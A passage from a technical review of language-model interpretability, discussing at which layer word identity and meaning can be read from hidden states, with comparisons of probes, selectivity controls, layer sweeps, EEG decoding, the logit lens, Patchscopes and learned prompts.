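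Much of the gap between the two properties could also come from task difficulty. There are far more lexemes than inflection categories, and most errors were on rare lexemes.

Next-token prediction can't explain the whole decline either. Among the English results, the steepest drops were in BERT-type models, which read a sentence in both directions instead of predicting the next token. BERT Base fell from 86% to 51% and DeBERTa-v3-Large from 91% to 31%. These drops are hard to reconcile with Voita and colleagues' finding that information about the current token returns in masked-word models, although they measured frequent tokens rather than lexemes. Li and Subramani suggest another possible cause, which is that vectors move away from the individual token as they take in more context.

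The decline also develops during training. Probes identified lexemes better on early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B than on later ones. The results also depend on which vector the researcher records. In the middle layers, probes identified about 60% to 90% of English lexemes from the residual stream, but only 20% to 40% from the attention outputs. Recording the attention outputs instead of the residual stream would therefore make the word seem to disappear much too early.

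### Does low selectivity mean that the probe read only the surface?

A probe can reach high accuracy by memorising which answer goes with which word. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word form a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs, and trained a second probe to predict these labels. Since the labels follow no rule, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

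selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random labels with 71.2%, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26 points. A more flexible probe did about as well on parts of speech, at 97.3%, but memorised the random labels much better, at 92.8%, which reduced its selectivity to 4.5 points.

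Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26). Hewitt and Liang attribute the first layer's higher accuracy to words being easier to recognise there, which helps the probe even if the layer represents parts of speech no better. A layer sweep that reports only accuracy can favour early layers for the same reason.

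Li and Subramani report selectivity of 40 to 60 points for inflection but close to zero for lexemes, and conclude that the high lexeme accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations. This doesn't follow, because the control task for lexemes is almost the same as the real one. Nearly every form belongs to a single lexeme, as *walked* belongs to *walk*, with few exceptions such as *saw*, which can belong to "see" or to the tool. A probe that can identify *walked* can therefore map it to either its lexeme or its random label. If every lexeme occurred in only one form, the two tasks would hardly differ, and selectivity would be near zero whatever else the vectors contained. Inflection is different because one category covers many words, so a probe that finds a general sign of the past tense has a large advantage over one that memorises individual words.

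Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) also give direct evidence that a control task measures more than the probe's ability to memorise. In *Probing via Prompting*, they trained probes to predict random part-of-speech labels from GPT-2's vectors, then repeated the test after replacing the model's weights with random numbers. Accuracy fell from 49% to 36% for a linear probe and from 70% to 46% for a more flexible one. High accuracy on random labels therefore partly indicates that the vectors identify the word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, is more cautious than Li and Subramani and concludes that one cannot tell what the probe relied on when selectivity is low.

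Li and Subramani's detailed results for English also show that lexeme selectivity is low but above zero. The table gives the linear probes' results for Llama 3 8B. Random-label accuracy is lexeme accuracy minus selectivity.

| Relative depth | Lexeme accuracy | Random-label accuracy | Lexeme selectivity | Inflection accuracy | Inflection selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.4% | 86.7% | −0.3 | 91.2% | 4.1 |
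| 25% | 79.4% | 66.2% | 13.2 | 97.1% | 51.6 |
| 50% | 79.6% | 65.0% | 14.6 | 97.4% | 48.2 |
| 75% | 81.6% | 67.6% | 14.0 | 97.6% | 47.4 |
| 100% | 74.9% | 63.2% | 11.7 | 96.2% | 49.7 |

In the first quarter of the network, accuracy on random labels drops by about 20 points, but accuracy on lexemes drops by only 7. The exact form becomes hard to read more quickly than the lexeme does, as one would expect if the vectors of *walk*, *walks* and *walked* became more alike. Selectivity peaks at between 13 and 18 points in the BERT, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 models. This is mild evidence that the middle layers represent something more general than the word form. That may not be meaning, because *walk* and *walked* also share most of their letters.

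The accuracies in the table also give no clear upper limit on which layer to choose. The probe identifies three quarters of the lexemes even at the last layer, so this measure alone gives little reason to prefer a middle layer to a later one.

A fairer control would let the probe keep any shortcut it might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a different question, where a vector's position in a chain of reasoning could reveal the answer. One of its controls shuffles labels only among vectors at the same position, so position can't help the probe tell those vectors apart. For lexemes, one could shuffle labels among words that look alike, or leave some forms out of the training data. If a probe trained only on *walk* and *walks* then recognised *walked*, it couldn't have memorised the answer.

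### Are the tokens gone, or only unreadable?

A probe can fail even when the vector still encodes which tokens were read, and in the strict mathematical sense it almost always does. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost certainly produce different vectors at their last tokens.

The proof treats the distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of falling in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They then show that ordinary training doesn't move the weights into the zero-probability set.

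They also compared about 5 billion pairs of real prompts and found no two identical vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' vectors was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the last layer. Prompts therefore don't converge on the same vector in deeper layers, even though the input becomes harder to recover with probes.

Nikolaou and colleagues recovered the exact text of 100 prompts from GPT-2's vectors. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until the model reproduces the recorded vector. But it needs the vectors at all positions of a layer. Given "northeastern", it would recover *_n* from the vector at *_n*, not from the one at *astern*. In principle, the last vector alone determines the whole prompt, but they leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that vector to future work. *Recovering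 Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) identifies efficient computation as the remaining difficulty even when the vectors at all positions are available.

By contrast, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues at Apple (2026) argue in *TIDE* that once the middle layers erase the difference between two tokens, later layers cannot recover it. They put pairs of similar words, such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", into the same sentences and compared the vectors in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The distances were close to zero in most layers.

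However, they grew again in the last few layers. Because the preceding text was the same for both words, this growth could only have come from the small difference that remained, so that difference can't have disappeared. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) hints at the same conclusion, reporting that linear probes' accuracy on the current token partly recovers in later layers.

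Jaiswal and colleagues argue more convincingly that such a small difference may be of little use. For any feed-forward block, the difference between two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the two inputs. A block can therefore produce very different outputs from two nearly identical vectors only if it is also very sensitive to other small changes. This means two vectors can remain mathematically distinct but differ too little for the difference to be useful in the next block.

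The early drop that Feucht and colleagues found may also depend on how they trained their probes. Each linear probe learned one fixed direction per vocabulary entry from a random sample of text. If the model encodes *he* differently once it belongs to a finished word, a direction learned mostly from other positions would not detect it. The checks for rare tokens don't rule this out. A better test would train a probe only on the last positions of multi-token words. If that probe also failed, linear probes in general could not recover the tokens, not just probes trained on ordinary text.

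Models can often spell out a multi-token word from a single vector, using methods such as Patchscopes, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes as a way for models to interpret their own vectors. This shows that the vector still encodes the word, but not necessarily which tokens were read, because a model that has learned how to write "northeastern" could produce the spelling from the word's identity alone.

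When choosing a layer, whether a simple method can read the tokens from the vectors matters more than whether they could be recovered in principle. The cosine similarity between *boat* and *ship* depends mainly on the largest components of their vectors, so a trace that only a search through the vocabulary can find will hardly affect it. But even if a probe fails to detect spelling, spelling can still affect the similarity through components that the probe never learned to use.

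## What do layer sweeps find, and why does the best layer move with the task?

The evidence so far puts the lower limit for split words in Llama-2-7B at about layer 6, with no clear upper limit. A layer sweep looks for the best layer directly, by repeating one measurement at every layer. For telling apart the senses of a word in Llama-2-7B, the best layer is 8 or 11 when read at the word itself, but 21 when read at the end of a prompt that asks for the word's meaning. The best layers found in newer models vary even more, largely because the sweeps measure different things or place the words in different texts.

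### How a sweep works

A sweep takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of texts and record the vector at the chosen position after every layer.
2. Compute the same score from each layer's vectors, such as a probe's accuracy.
3. Choose the layer with the highest score on one part of the data, the development set.
4. Report that layer's score on the test set, which played no part in the choice.

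Without the last step, the result would look too good, because the highest of 33 scores usually owes something to luck.

Which layer counts as best also depends on what is scored. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) points out that some studies score a probe, others the similarity between two whole layers, and others a geometric property such as curvature. The best layers these studies report aren't directly comparable.

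### Telling word senses apart in Llama-2

Liu and colleagues used the Word-in-Context task, which is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and people reach about 80%.

At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the word's two vectors and answered "same meaning" if it exceeded a threshold. Typical similarities differ between layers, so they set a separate threshold for each layer using 638 development items. They then measured accuracy on 1,400 test items.

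Cosine similarity can make even unrelated words look similar, because the vectors at a layer tend to point in a similar direction. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by standardising the vectors. For each of the 4,096 numbers in a vector, they subtracted the average across samples and divided by the standard deviation. This removes what all the vectors have in common, and it raised the best accuracy in every setting by 1.6 to 3.6 points.

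| Where they read the vector | Best layer, standardised | Accuracy | Best layer, uncorrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word in the plain sentence | 11 | 63.6% | 6 | 60.9% |
| The word in a second copy of the sentence | 8 | 68.1% | 9 | 64.5% |
| The colon at the end of a prompt | 21 | 72.7% | 28 | 71.1% |
| The word in BERT-large (24 layers) | 22 | 71.0% | 23 | 67.8% |

The gap between layers 8 and 11 probably means little. Standardisation alone moves the best layer for the plain sentence from 6 to 11, and without it that layer comes earlier than the repeated sentence's best layer instead of later. An accuracy near 65% on 1,400 items also has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so several layers around each peak could be equally good. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, summarise the result as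 a peak around layers 6–8, but the best layers at the word's own position range from 6 to 11.

### Why the reading position moves the peak

Repeating the sentence improved accuracy by 4.5 points because the second copy of the word comes after the whole sentence. Verbs gained slightly more than nouns (6.9 points against 5.9). They also had more room to improve because 19.2% of the target verbs began the sentence, with no earlier words to reveal their meaning, compared with 14.3% of the nouns.

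Accuracy at the word rose over the lower layers and then fell, in both the plain and the repeated sentence. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to the shift towards predicting the next token. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) explains that this shift could blur meaning because two texts with very different meanings can end in similar vectors if they are likely to continue in the same way. For example, "bank" in a text about rivers and "bank" in a text about money could both come before "was". Accuracy at the last layer was still above chance, so some information about the sense remains.

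The prompt changes what the model has to predict. After 'In this sentence "the bank of the river", "bank" means in one word:', the next token should be the meaning of "bank", so the later layers move towards that meaning instead of away from it. This explains why the prompted setting peaks later and has the highest accuracy of the Llama-2 settings. But the vector at the colon is part of the model's computation of an answer, and Liu and colleagues caution that the result depends on the wording of the prompt.

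BERT-large peaks late for a similar reason, since its training task concerns the word at each position rather than the next one.

To check this explanation, Liu and colleagues also read the token just before the word in the second copy, such as the "the" before the second "bank" in "the bank of the river the bank of the river". The first copy makes "bank" predictable there. Accuracy at this position rose with depth, while accuracy at "bank" itself rose and then fell, which supports the idea that late layers represent the next word. However, the predicted token is "bank" in either sense, so a vector that separates the senses must also encode something about the sentence, possibly its topic.

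The same doubt applies to the whole task. Both sentences contain the same word, so a vector that recorded only whether the text was about rivers or finance could score well. Marques and colleagues designed their toolkit around the same kind of comparison, collecting a single written word, such as "current", from texts on physics, economics and geography. Every occurrence starts from the same embedding, so any separation at later layers must come from context rather than spelling. But this doesn't show whether the vector represents the word's sense or the subject of the text. Neither design compares *boat* with *ship*, so neither tests for a word concept as defined here.

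### Different targets in the same model

Two sweeps of Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, found different peaks. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (2025) gave the model two-word texts such as "An apple" and used classifiers to predict which of 20 properties people had reported for each object. Accuracy was highest at layers 2–7, then fell, and rose again in the final layers. The late rise could come from the model predicting the next word, since the likely continuations of "An apple" depend on what an apple is.

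Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found a later peak when they compared the senses of ambiguous words. They measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between a word's vectors in two sentences. The table gives the median distances for words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank".

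| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 (0–6) | 0.55 (7–16) | 0.48 (17–27) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 (0–14) | 0.63 (15–48) | 0.42 (49–63) |

The two targets plausibly need different amounts of processing. The model can get the properties of an apple from the word itself, and a two-word text adds almost nothing to them. But it has to bring in information from the rest of the sentence before it can separate two senses of "bank".

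The distances are only a rough measure of sense. In "The bank of the river was muddy", one of Scott and colleagues' examples, the helpful words come after "bank" and cannot affect its vector, so its distance from "bank" in another sentence reflects other differences in the preceding text. As a control, Scott and colleagues compared words with a single meaning in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distance in the middle layers was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for ambiguous words. But the control doesn't remove the effect of topic, because the reordered sentences share all their words, while the sentences for ambiguous words mostly don't.

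Late-layer vectors can still carry the distinction even though the distances between them are smaller. When Scott and colleagues moved a late vector from one sentence into the other, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence it came from. At the very end of the network, this is almost guaranteed, because the model computes its prediction from the replaced vector. Still, the result shows that two vectors can lead to quite different predictions even as their cosine similarity rises. A sweep based on cosine similarity could therefore place the upper limit too early for a method sensitive to smaller differences.

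The best layer for separating a word's senses also varied by model family in earlier work on BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, cited by Scott and colleagues.

### The same words in different texts

The surrounding text can change which layer is best, even when the model, words and score stay the same. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 5,000 common English nouns. In each trial, they gave a model one noun and asked it to choose the two most closely related to it from 16 others. They used the choices from 313 trials per noun to calculate a similarity between any two nouns. At each layer, they correlated these similarities with the cosine similarities between the nouns' vectors, after subtracting the average vector to correct for crowding.

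The match was best at around 30% of the depth when the vectors came from a question such as "What is the meaning of the word boat?", and at around 72% when each noun's vectors were averaged over 50 ordinary sentences. In a 32-layer model, those depths are about layer 10 and layer 23.

Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over many sentences mixes different senses and topics. This would explain why the match was weaker in the early and middle layers (a correlation of 0.31 against 0.47), but not why the peak came later. Their score reflects association as well as shared meaning, since a model might reasonably choose "harbour" as one of the words closest to "boat".

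Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, found a different effect of averaging when they trained probes to predict human data about words. They covered 58 properties, including how often a word occurs, how concrete it is and how pleasant people find it. Their ten models included Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-20B. Averaging over 50 sentences scored best, slightly ahead of the question about the word's meaning, and both scored clearly higher than the word alone. With either kind of context, scores stayed at 80% to 90% of their peak over large parts of the network, so the exact layer mattered less than for isolated words.

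The two studies may differ on averaging because a trained probe can use only the part of a vector that predicts a property, while cosine similarity compares whole vectors. If averaging leaves the useful part intact but changes other parts, it could help a probe and still harm a direct comparison between words.

Tikhomirova and Wulff also found that, across models, the best layer for predicting word frequency came earlier than the best layers for predicting concreteness and pleasantness. A sweep that scored layers by how well they predict frequency would therefore choose a layer too early for properties that have more to do with meaning.

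They ranked layers by selectivity, defined here as the share of variance a probe explains minus its score on shuffled ratings. The scores on shuffled ratings were negative, as low as −0.58, so subtracting them raised selectivity, and a layer could rank higher simply because the probe did worse on shuffled ratings there. This mattered in BERT-type models, where the last fifth of the layers contained 7% of the best layers by selectivity but 30% by the uncorrected score. In models that predict the next token, the figure was below 1% by either measure, so the evidence against their last layers is much stronger.

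### One token or the whole word

Most of these sweeps average the vectors of a word's tokens, so their results are hard to apply to the last subword position. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* mentions that averaging seemed to work better than using the last token alone, but this was based only on informal checks.

*Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast for the names of drug groups in Llama-based models. Probes separated the groups almost perfectly when given the sum of a name's token vectors, but did much worse with individual tokens. The paper infers that the meaning is spread over the tokens. However, the individual tokens include the early ones in each name, so the relevant comparison for choosing a position is between the sum and the last token.

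### Brain recordings during reading

Brain recordings provide a way to compare layers using data from outside the model. In *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) recorded electrical activity from one person's scalp as they read stories and articles, one word at a time, for about 51 hours. They trained decoders to match half a second of this signal to Llama-3.1-8B's vector for the word on the screen, taken at the word's last subword position. They repeated this for the embedding and all 32 layers.

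*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) used layer 20, on the assumption that the final layer would carry more information about the next token. When the same team later swept the layers, the best one for identifying the word was much earlier. They measured how often the right word was among the decoder's ten best guesses and subtracted the rate expected by chance. All the candidates came from the same passage, so the topic could not help. For a decoder that used only the current half second of signal, this gain was 10.1 percentage points at the embedding, 11.8 at layer 1, 9.7 at layer 20 and 7.6 at layer 32. A decoder that could also use the signal from earlier words did best at layer 2, with a gain of 16.8 points.

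The early layers still represent the input token strongly, and the decoder can use anything that distinguishes one word from another, possibly including word length. This early peak is therefore not evidence that layer 1 or 2 contains the concept.

The gain for rare words peaked at a later layer. For the decoder with access to earlier words, it rose from 3.3 points at the embedding to 12.6 at layer 8. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that rare words benefit from targets that contain more context. Assembling the word from its tokens may also contribute, since rare words tend to have more tokens. Llama-3.1 splits "corkscrew" into *c*, *orks* and *crew*, so the target at layer 0 is just the embedding of *crew*. Comparing rare words of one token with rare words of several would help separate the two explanations.

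The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that other brain studies have often found the best match in the middle of the network. Marquardt and colleagues point out that such studies usually predict the brain signal from the model's vectors, often using slow measurements of blood flow. A signal that spans several words should match layers that combine several words. Marquardt and colleagues' score instead depends on telling one word from another within a passage.

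### Why sentence embeddings don't settle the matter

A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole text, used for tasks such as search. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 such tasks. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. The pattern held for models of different designs, including Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which doesn't use attention.

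These results are a good reason not to use the last layer by default, but they give little evidence about which earlier layer suits a single word. The tasks include sorting customer requests by purpose, grouping scientific papers by subject and finding duplicate questions. A vector can do well at these by capturing the general topic, even if it no longer distinguishes *boat* from *ship* or *harbour*. Middle layers also have a drawback for sentences, as *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* reports that errors caused by shared wording are most frequent there.

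Skean and colleagues' explanation for the middle layers also concerns whole texts. They measured how widely the token vectors of a text spread out, using the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between them. Each eigenvalue shows how much of the variation lies along one direction. Dividing each by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, from which they calculate an entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

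Low entropy means that a few directions account for most of the variation. In Pythia-410M, a model that predicts the next token, entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues suggest that these layers filter out detail while keeping what matters for the task. If the task is to summarize a text, that detail may include the differences between individual words, but the vector may need to preserve those differences if someone wants to read the concept of one word.

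In the brain recordings, the two goals call for different layers of the same model. When Marquardt and colleagues drew the candidate words from many different passages, so that recognising the passage also helped, the decoder with access to earlier words did best at layer 9 instead of layer 2. For the decoder given only the current half second, the gain from recognising the passage grew from 1.0 point at the embedding to 7.2 points at the last layer, while it became worse at identifying the word.

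## Why do the logit lens and Patchscopes point to different layers?

The logit lens and Patchscopes both turn a vector back into text, which lets a researcher see whether it still identifies the word. In Llama-2-7B, Kaplan and colleagues recovered the most words around layer 15 with the logit lens and at layers 5 to 7 with Patchscopes. The two experiments used different words, which may explain part of the gap. The rest probably arises because the logit lens needs a vector close to the word's own entry in the vocabulary, while Patchscopes needs one that the model can process as input.

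### Comparing a vector with the vocabulary

The logit lens treats a vector from any layer as if it had come out of the last one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives the formula:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream at one position and layer, norm is the model's final rescaling, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. Each row's dot product with the rescaled h is the score for that row's entry, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. At the last layer, this calculation reproduces the model's own prediction. At earlier layers, it works only to the extent that the model already represents words in the same directions as at the output.

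In this form, the lens is a poor tool for finding the current word, because the model uses the rows of W_U to predict the next one. Kaplan and colleagues therefore replaced W_U with the input embedding matrix. Its row for *boat* is the vector the model starts from when it reads *boat*, so a close match suggests that the position represents a word already read. They found nearly the same pattern with cosine similarity, so the result doesn't depend on some embeddings being longer than others.

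The replacement matters only in models with separate input and output embedding matrices, such as Llama-2-7B. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both, so a match with *boat* could mean either that the model has just read the word or that it expects the word next.

Kaplan and colleagues took Wikipedia words that have their own token and split each at random into two to five pieces, such as *ca* and *ts* for "cats". They gave the model these pieces after the 100 tokens that preceded the word in the article. A word counted as recovered if its embedding was the closest to the vector at the last piece. The recovery rate was high from layer 8, passed 80% at layer 15, and then fell. Leaving out the preceding text lowered the rates only slightly.

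They also tried misspelled words such as "develoment", which splits into *de*, *vel* and *oment*. At the peak, again around layer 15, the closest entry was the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases. Joining the pieces would only reproduce the misspelling, so in these cases the model had mapped them to the intended word.

### Letting the model write the word

Patchscopes moves a vector from one run of a model into another. In the notation of *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), the researcher records the vector h at position i and layer ℓ of a source text, may transform it with a function f, and inserts it at position i* and layer ℓ* of a target prompt:

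h*(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

After the vector is inserted, the model runs its remaining layers and generates text. *Patchscopes* (2024), which introduced the framework, treats the logit lens as one configuration of it, where the vector is inserted unchanged after the last layer and only the unembedding remains. The two methods therefore differ mainly in how much computation follows the insertion.

Kaplan and colleagues inserted the vector at the bottom of the model, in place of an embedding, so all 32 blocks processed it again. Their prompt was "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the vector at X. They used words that Llama-2 normally splits into several tokens. These words have no vocabulary entry, so the logit lens cannot return them whole. They counted a success only if the model wrote the whole word. When their text and figure captions place a peak at slightly different layers, the table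 gives a range.

| | Logit lens, artificially split words | Logit lens, misspelled words | Patchscopes, naturally split words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best layers | 15–17 | about 15 | 5–7 |
| Recovered at the best layers | over 80% | about 40% | 64% |
| Recovered from at least one layer | 93.2% | 66% | 77.4% |

The remaining 22.6% of naturally split words were not recovered from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's inner lexicon may not contain them.

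### How much could the words explain?

The naturally split words are usually rarer, which could lower the Patchscopes rate but wouldn't explain why Patchscopes peaks earlier.

The way the words were split might explain part of the gap between the two peaks. In Llama-2's training data, "northeastern" was always split into the same four tokens, but "cats" was probably rarely split into *ca* and *ts*. Unfamiliar pieces may take longer to combine, which would delay the logit lens's peak for reasons unrelated to the lens. This delay is unlikely to explain the whole gap, which is about ten layers. In Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments, which also used artificial splits, going from two tokens to six delayed assembly by only four layers.

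Patchscopes doesn't need a word to have a vocabulary entry, so it can read the artificially split words too. Running it on them at every layer would show how much of the gap between the two methods' layers remains when both read the same words.

### What the logit lens rewards

For the logit lens to report "cats", the word has to outweigh the last piece's own embedding, which stays in the residual stream. In a simplified case, suppose the embeddings e(ts) and e(cats) have length 1 and are at right angles, and the vector at *ts* is:

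h = e(ts) + a · e(cats)

The dot product of h with e(ts) is 1, and with e(cats) it is a, so the lens's top token is *ts* whenever a is below 1. Even at a = 0.9, when nearly half of the vector represents *cats*, the lens does not detect the word.

Kaplan and colleagues found a lag of this kind. When they applied the logit lens to the feed-forward blocks' outputs instead of the residual stream, the correct forms of misspelled words appeared a few layers earlier. The blocks added the word to the stream before it became the stream's closest match.

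The lens can also miss a word because a layer's coordinates differ from those of the embedding table. Suppose a layer rotated the vectors of all words in the same way. The similarity between *boat* and *ship* would stay the same, because a rotation preserves angles, but their similarity to their own embeddings would drop. The lens could then fail at a layer where comparing *boat* directly with *ship* works well. The lens peaks at layer 15 because the stream best matches the embedding table there, but words may be best arranged relative to each other at a different layer.

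For adding new words to a model's vocabulary, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a correction for such changes. At each layer, they looked for the rotation or reflection T that brings the vectors h(t) of all single tokens closest to their embeddings e(t):

minimise Σ ‖T h(t) − e(t)‖², with T limited to transformations that preserve lengths and angles

Repeating the split-word experiment with T applied first would show how much of the lens's late peak comes from changed coordinates.

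### What Patchscopes rewards

Patchscopes can recover a word even when the vector still represents its last subword more strongly, because the model can continue processing the vector. This resembles the patching result from layer 2, where later blocks recovered most of the word from an unfinished vector. But the target prompt contains none of the earlier subwords, so the inserted vector must already contain the necessary information from them. This explains why Patchscopes recovers few words before layers 3 to 4 and many soon afterwards.

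The decline after layer 7 is harder to interpret because the first blocks have learned to process embeddings. A vector from layer 5 may still be similar enough to an embedding, but a vector from layer 20 also contains information about the context and a prediction, and vectors generally grow longer with depth. The model may fail to repeat the word simply because it cannot process the later vector.

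Other evidence suggests that the hidden state still contains the word after the Patchscopes peak. The logit lens does best at layer 15, well past that peak, and the probes that Li and Subramani trained on Llama 3 8B could still identify three quarters of lexemes at the last layer. An early Patchscopes peak is therefore good evidence that the hidden state contains the word by that layer, but weak evidence that the word disappears soon afterwards.

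A researcher can reduce the mismatch by choosing a better f, which Kaplan and colleagues left out of this test. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* trains small adapters for this purpose on pairs of vectors and labels. But a trained adapter can itself learn something about the labels, so it needs the same kind of control as a probe.

### Spelling a word without its meaning

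To repeat a word, a model needs its spelling, and it can sometimes produce a spelling that means nothing in context. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) applied the same technique to every token of a word, not just the last. Their main example was "Layla", which is split into *L*, *ay* and *la*. The model could write "Lay" from the layer 1 vector at *ay*, but it could not write "Layla" from the vector at *la* until layer 5. They saw this step-by-step merging in several languages, including English and Gujarati.

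"Lay" is a fragment of a name here, unrelated to the verb "lay". Its recovery shows that the vector combines two tokens, and recovering a whole word could show the same thing. The early recovery of "northeastern" would then show that its tokens have been combined before the vector contains much information about the direction the word names.

Mehta and colleagues also state the rule for success formally. In their general version, a word w passes if the output from at least one position and one layer begins with w:

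success(w) = Match(y(1,1), w) or Match(y(1,2), w) or … or Match(y(n,L), w)

Here y(i,ℓ) is the text that the model generates from the vector at token i and layer ℓ. This rule gives a three-token word in a 32-layer model 96 attempts. Kaplan and colleagues use only the last token, which still leaves one attempt per layer. Rates for "at least one layer" are therefore at least as high as the rate at any single layer, and they don't identify a layer that works for most words.

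*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* cites evidence that familiar word associations can override the inserted vector while the model is writing. The model then produces a plausible word that reveals little about the vector. The 22.6% of words that were not recovered may therefore include some that the model does represent.

A different target prompt can be used to elicit a word's meaning instead of its spelling. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes a prompt with three names and a short description of each, beginning "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". The vector replaces a fourth name, and the model generates a description from it. For a common noun, the examples could be dictionary definitions. A correct definition of "corkscrew" would be better evidence of meaning than a correct spelling, and the best layer for definitions may differ from the best layer for repetition.

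### Learning a prompt for each layer

In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski replaced the written prompt with a learned one. The model receives only two vectors, one from the last token of a name and one that serves as the instruction. They trained a separate instruction vector for each layer to make the model write the name, and left the model itself unchanged. The names came from a collection of news texts, and 87% of those in the test set had two or more tokens.

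Morand and colleagues got the best results from middle layers, with up to 65% of names regenerated exactly. In Phi-2, which has 32 layers, the rate was 64% at layer 20. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they inserted the vectors in place of embeddings, yet their best layers come much later than layers 5 to 7. One possible reason is that a learned instruction helps the model handle unusual input from deeper layers. The models or the material could also explain the difference, since they tested Phi and Pythia models on names. Still, the result shows that the best layer isn't always early when vectors replace embeddings.

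The instruction vector can't contain the answers, since in Phi-2 it has only 2,560 numbers and has to work for thousands of names. Morand and colleagues also trained new instructions for random sequences of three tokens from the same texts, and Phi-2 regenerated only 9% of these. The model therefore has no general ability to list the last three tokens it has read, and names are special in some way. Familiarity seems to explain much of the difference, because a name's frequency in a large text collection mattered more than its number of tokens.

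But the 65% also includes names that the model can guess from the last token alone. At layer 0, the last token's embedding contains no information about the tokens before it, and Phi-2 still regenerated 33% of names from it. Some of these names have only one token, and others presumably end in a token that makes the rest easy to guess. The layers therefore add closer to 30 percentage points than 65.

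### When the average beats the last token

Averaging the embeddings of all tokens in a name raised the layer 0 rate from 33% to 51%. An average of embeddings contains every token but not their order, so the model can scramble them, as when it turned "ITALY" into "YALIT". The last token's vector reached rates of up to 64% in the middle layers, so by then it holds more than a mixture of tokens. Averaging all the tokens' vectors generally worked better than using only the last token's vector in later layers as well.

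The average lost its advantage when the task required knowledge of the thing named. Morand and colleagues used 50 examples to fit a linear map from landmarks' vectors to their countries' vectors, then asked the model to write the country. The last token's vector did better than the average. A second method of improving respelling, a trained linear layer that cleans the vector, also made the country harder to recover.

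The vector that worked best for writing "Eiffel Tower" was not the best for finding France, which is a reason not to choose a position or layer by how well the model can repeat the word.

The failed attempts make the same distinction visible. The following come from Phi-2 at layer 15.

| Original name | What the model wrote | What seems to have survived |
|---|---|---|
| Rangoon | Yangon | the city, under its other name |
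| Wenchang | Changsha | a Chinese place name |
| Kim Pan Keun | Lee Dong-kook | a Korean personal name |
| IGLS | GLIS | the letters, in the wrong order |
| Lahd | Hlad | the letters, in the wrong order |

An exact-match score counts all five as equal failures. For someone looking for a concept, "Yangon" is a success and "GLIS" is not.

Phi-2's 93% with the original text in view also came from layer 20. The model could copy the name from the text, so the vector only had to indicate which words to copy. That is easier than storing the spelling, but it still worked at most 19% of the time for random three-token sequences. Morand and colleagues take this as a sign that models handle names as units and copy the exact wording from the context when needed. In a separate experiment, they could train a vector, starting from noise, to make the model write almost any name of moderate length, so a single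 vector does have room for the spelling.

The Entity Lens applies this method to every token of a text. When Phi-2 processed "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the vector at *Lights* produced "City of Lights" at layer 6 and "Paris" at layer 26. By the last layer, the vector at *landmark* produced "Eiffel Tower". One example proves little, but it illustrates how a method that rewards exact repetition could select an early layer, even though a later one contains more information about what the phrase refers to.

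### Why the tuned lens doesn't settle it

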